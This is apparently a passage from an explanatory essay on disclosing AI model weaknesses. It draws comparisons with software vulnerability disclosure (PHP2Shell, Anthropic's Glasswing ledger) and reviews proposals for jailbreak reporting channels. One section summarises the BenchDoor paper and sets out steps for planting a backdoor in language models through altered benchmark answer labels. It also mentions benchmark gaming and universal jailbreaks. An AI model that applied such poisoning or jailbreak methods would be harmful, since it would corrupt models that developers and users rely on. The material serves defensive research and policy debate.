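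Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran this check in July 2026. Seven models each drew every combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times, producing 1,008 pictures, and another model rated the pictures from 1 to 5. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles ranked fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations.

Pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw, so Castillo also adjusted for difficulty. No model was significantly better at drawing a pelican riding a bicycle than expected from its other drawings. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a small advantage on bicycles, but with 21 such comparisons, chance alone would produce about one result that strong.

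The check could have missed moderate cheating because its margins of error were about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. The adjustment also compared each model with the average of all seven, so it would have hidden any boost they all shared. However, a large shared boost would be hard to reconcile with 42nd place.

Castillo thinks it more plausible that developers train models to draw SVGs in general, which Google does openly. A model trained that way would improve at all 48 combinations, so Castillo's test could not distinguish it from a model that is better overall. *163 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”* (Willison, 2026) shows that by November 2026 Willison thought Gemini's pelicans had been "great for a while now" and had added a harder prompt, in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot. Google knows about the pelicans, because it showed off Gemini 4 Carbon with a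 game about one cycling around its campus. Castillo tested an older Gemini, so Google may have trained its newer models more narrowly. But if the pelican test's fame did encourage Google to work on SVGs, its models gained a skill that is useful beyond this one picture.

Some people have tried to sabotage any such training. Steve Cosman's project publishes wrongly labelled pictures for models to learn from, including a bear on a snowboard labelled "pelican riding a bicycle". Willison (2026) approves of the project in *scosman/pelicans_riding_bicycles*.

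### Benchmarks as bait

A developer who notices Cosman's bear will leave it out of the training data, but *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how someone could publish harmful data that a developer would want to keep. The paper's method, BenchDoor, exploits developers' habit of choosing training data that raises benchmark scores. The harmful data does raise the score, but it also plants a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. The paper uses "adversarial benchmark" to mean a benchmark built or altered for a hostile purpose, such as planting a backdoor, whether or not models fail it.

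One version uses MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test:

1. The attacker changes how the answer options are labelled in 5% of the questions, marks option A as correct in each of those, and publishes the altered test.
2. The developer asks a language model to write new training questions based on the published ones.
3. The developer removes any new question that is too similar to an original, then trains on the rest.

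A small Qwen model's score rose from 58.5% to 93.4%. On new questions with the altered labels, the model gave the attacker's answer 99.4% of the time.

The score rose in all 30 combinations of three tests, two small models and five versions of the attack, and the backdoor worked at least 82% of the time. Filters that look for unusual text or for examples that are hard for a model to learn caught almost none of the altered items. When the developer trained on preferences between pairs of answers, however, the backdoor worked at most 30% of the time. Wu, Hong and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not test whether real developers would adopt the data.

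The experiment also suggests that a developer can remove near-duplicates of test questions from training data in good faith and still report a badly inflated score on an honest benchmark. The same Qwen model's MMLU score rose by 35 points after training on the rewritten test questions, but by only 2.3 points after training on separate practice data. The altered answers could explain about 5 of the 35 points, because the model learned to give the answers that the attacker had marked as correct. Most of the rest probably came from knowledge of the test itself, which survived both the rewriting and the removal of close copies.

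## Comparison with software flaws that were published and patched

Programmers have published software flaws for decades, and the records of what happened next are better than those for AI models. When someone finds a flaw, the *vendor* (the company or group that maintains the program) can fix it with a patch. The dates of the report, the publication and the patch are often public.

Under *full disclosure*, the finder publishes everything at once, so the vendor, its customers and criminals all learn of the flaw at the same time. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the vendor first and keeps quiet for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the vendor prepares a patch. The finder can publish when the embargo ends even if no patch exists, so the vendor can't ignore the report indefinitely. A *bug bounty* is a reward that a vendor pays for private reports. Some vendors require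 finders to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which removes the pressure of a deadline if it has no end date.

### Whether publication speeds up the fix

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, measured how vendors respond when a flaw is published. They used records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and CERT/CC, a US centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors. They estimated that publication made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source vendors were faster than the rest.

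If a vendor has a 1% chance per day of patching a secret flaw, half of such flaws will still be unpatched after about ten weeks. At 2.5% per day, the time it takes to patch half of them falls to about four weeks.

By contrast, Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, made a simple plot of flaws from 2001 to 2003 and found that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than those reported only to the vendor. This could happen even if publication speeds up every patch, because finders may tend to report the worst flaws privately and vendors may fix those first. Arora and colleagues' estimate is the better guide because it accounts for severity, but the choice of which flaws to publish wasn't random. Some finders may have published because they knew that a patch was close.

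Publication also seems to attract attackers. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) found that vendors responded quickly to disclosure, but attacks also became more frequent. Flaws remain dangerous after a patch is released because many customers are slow to install it. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study in which, for about nine of 15 months, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them.

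### PHP in October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Two flaws in it, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The PHP Foundation learns of one of the flaws, but nobody fixes it |
| Earlier in 2026 | Researchers at Calif, a security company, build working attacks and report them privately |
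| 17 October | First reported attempts to attack servers |
| One day before the planned release | Information about the flaws leaks |
| 21 October | PHP's maintainers release emergency patches, and widespread attack activity begins soon afterwards |
| 23 October | Another flaw that lets attackers run code becomes public |
| 19 November | The maintainers patch seven critical flaws, including a gap left by the October fix |

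Sources give two accounts of the delay since 2024. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) writes that the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them at the time. In *A structural failure*, Constantin (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, says it stalled for months. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) adds that the project had too few specialists and made decisions by consensus. On either account, the flaw became more dangerous while it went unfixed, because by 2026 Calif's researchers could use AI to help turn it into a working attack.

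The embargo held for months, but *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the vulnerabilities leaked a day before the planned release. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation blamed Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software. Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of attacks justified shipping the fixes early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't withstand scrutiny. A forum user also admitted to breaking the news embargo without knowing about the restrictions, according to *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* (Tom's Hardware).

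Judging the effect of publication depends partly on disputed reports of attempted attacks before the patches. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon observed one attempt. If these reports are right, somebody outside the embargo already knew enough to try an attack. But the mass activity began only after the patches came out, and a patch can reveal a flaw because anyone can compare the old code with the new.

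By 30 October, Whittaker thought websites had largely escaped a wave of mass hacks. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of a disaster doesn't show whether it had, because fast patching may have prevented one.

### Thousands of reports and few fixes

The PHP flaws got an emergency response because they threatened most of the web. Most reported flaws get much less attention. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find flaws in important software, and publishes the results in a ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a count by the security company VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and another 4,866 listed as reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the reported flaws therefore had a recorded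 fix.

This figure probably makes the gap look worse than it is. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reports by 2 November, of which maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The two counts also differ widely on recent progress. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November. The dashboard gained 208 over roughly the same period, up from the 421 patched flaws that Garrity (2026) gives for September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which gives it a reason to sharpen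 its criticism.

Even by Anthropic's count, reports are arriving faster than fixes. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reports and 97 patches in May. The share patched has since doubled, but the number of unpatched reports has tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. Not all the reports describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without outside review and warns that they may include false alarms. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck.

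Finders also cannot rely on a flaw staying private while the maintainer fixes it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will cut its standard embargo from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The 90-day embargo was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same bug soon. Anthropic now sees more rediscovery, because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. In the ledger, findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, which fits this explanation, though some of the rise may reflect better record-keeping.

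Rediscovery of a software flaw is comparable to general progress in AI models, because in both cases secrecy protects for less time as other people's tools improve. Retraining a model against a published defence may take much less work than fixing a software flaw, which still needs a maintainer's attention. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues needed only a short training run to beat Fawkes.

### Patches and retraining

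One of the October flaws arose when a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that PHP could then leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. An engineer can look for the places in the code where this happens, change them, and rerun the attack to check the repair. Engineers can miss something, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the November release had to complete the October fix. An engineer could also find the remaining fault in the code and remove it.

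Nobody can identify the lines of code that make KataGo, a Go-playing program, misjudge a ring of stones, and retraining it on known ring attacks left it vulnerable to others. A developer who retrains a language model to fix a flaw likewise can't trace the flaw to particular lines of code, and may leave variants of it that still work.

AI developers can deliver a fix more easily. PHP's maintainers could only offer the new version, and InfoQ describes server operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell that it had arrived. A company that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once, often without announcing the change. Attackers then can't compare the old and new code, and there is no long period when the fix is public but most customers don't have it.

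Developers of open-weight models can release a hardened version but can't recall the copies people already have. This is a problem when the weakness is a jailbreak, but it could help people who cloak their photos, because a shop that never updates its face recognition software may keep failing to recognise them.

The most important difference is whether the publisher wants developers to respond. Someone who reports a flaw in PHP wants the maintainers to fix it, so it helps if publication makes them do so two and a half times as fast. Someone who releases a cloak loses when developers adapt, so the same speedup would hurt them. Likewise, the backlog in Anthropic's ledger is bad for people who use the affected software, but if a face recognition company had a similar backlog of cloaks it had no time to train against, the people in the photos would benefit.

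Software disclosure rules rest on the assumption that the finder, the vendor and the public all want the weakness fixed, and disagree mainly about timing and credit. The rules can't be copied to a case where the protector wants the model to keep failing. They fit jailbreaks much better, because people who report them usually want the developer to block them.

### Reporting channels for jailbreaks

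*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) argued that people who find jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. Its main concern is universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. Posting one openly could help someone get instructions for a weapon before the developer reacts.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants have to be accepted and sign an NDA, and Anthropic's NDA covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. These agreements may prevent participants from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025 with evidence of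 a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished standards, although they have a commercial reason to make their models look safe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from acknowledging a report, since a record of the warning could be used as evidence of negligence.

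Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other developers about it, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company set up the programme after the US government reportedly had access to Claude Fable 5 suspended because of the model's hacking abilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave take this as a sign that a developer's openness depends more on outside pressure than on the size of the risk.

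They want every developer to accept reports all year, publish its grading standards, share jailbreaks with other developers and limit NDAs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, but would keep the full prompts and harmful answers private. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which would handle a report in four steps:

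1. It checks who the researcher is and accepts the report.
2. It grades the jailbreak by a common standard, with help from outside specialists.
3. It tells all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo.
4. After the embargo, it pays the researcher from a fund that the developers provide, helps them publish, and releases statistics on how long each developer took to fix its models.

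Google rejects disclosure programmes for jailbreaks. It says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a jailbreak method, and that Google did not guarantee a response.

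Google has a point about the fix, since retraining seldom stops an attacker who can redesign the attack. That is a reason to doubt any promise of a complete repair within 90 days, but not to refuse the report. A developer can watch for the reported method or add a temporary filter while it works on the broader problem. It is harder to decide when a fix is good enough to end the embargo. The PHP maintainers could check whether the attack still worked, but for a jailbreak the clearinghouse would have to choose an acceptable success rate and test rewritten versions of the prompt. Otherwise, developers could do well in its statistics by blocking only the exact wording they received.

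Experience with software suggests further difficulties. An embargo becomes harder to keep as more people learn the secret, and the clearinghouse would alert several developers and governments at once. The clearinghouse would also need enough staff to check the reports. Cornelißen notes that since 26 October, curl's maintainers have taken low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because of an "avalanche" of submissions. An embargo also does little for open-weight models, because people can keep using old copies after the jailbreak becomes public.

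Barton-Cooper and Gleave also have some interest in the outcome, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks. But readers can easily check their complaint about missing channels against the developers' published rules. Their case for accepting reports is stronger than their case for a single clearinghouse, which depends on developers cooperating and on a small organisation keeping dangerous prompts secure. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from six universities released in July 2026, may lead to a first version of the clearinghouse. It sends reports of AI weaknesses to CERT/CC.

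### When private reporting suits a protector

Private reporting to a developer makes sense for a protector who wants to change the model. Someone worried that chatbots can name anonymous writers might want the developer to make them refuse to do so. That person benefits from a quick fix, as does someone who reports a jailbreak. Publishing examples can put pressure on the developer, but it also shows stalkers what the model can do.

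Telling the face recognition company about a cloak early would defeat the cloak's purpose. A 90-day embargo would give the company three months to train against it before anyone downloaded it, and the protector would get nothing in return unless the company had agreed to leave cloaked people alone.

Coordinated disclosure does suit a researcher who discovers how to remove a cloak. The removal method is the flaw, and the toolmaker takes the place of the vendor. A private report gives the toolmaker time to improve the program and warn its users. An update can't protect pictures already collected, so keeping the method private helps a working artist, who will publish new pictures, more than someone hiding a face. It helps neither much if developers are likely to find the same method themselves.

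CAPTCHA flaws can be handled more like software flaws. A researcher who breaks a CAPTCHA can tell the website's operator, who can switch to a different test before the method becomes public. Switching helps less if general-purpose AI models can already solve the new test.

Toolmakers could also release a cloak in stages, giving it first to a few hundred people with an urgent need, such as artists waiting for a court ruling. This would make it harder for a developer to get examples, but one leaked copy would let the developer produce as many as it wanted. The PHP embargo broke even though most of those involved wanted the same thing. A toolmaker would have to keep the secret from companies that gain by learning it, and everyone outside the trial would go unprotected in the meantime.

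Toolmakers may find it more practical to publish one cloak for everyone and keep a substantially different one in reserve until the public version fails. A developer's training against the public version might also help against the reserve version, so toolmakers would need to test for that.

Makers of question sets usually want models to improve, so they have less reason to keep developers away. They can hold back one set of examples and send the rest to every developer at the same time, so that no company gains an advantage in the rankings.
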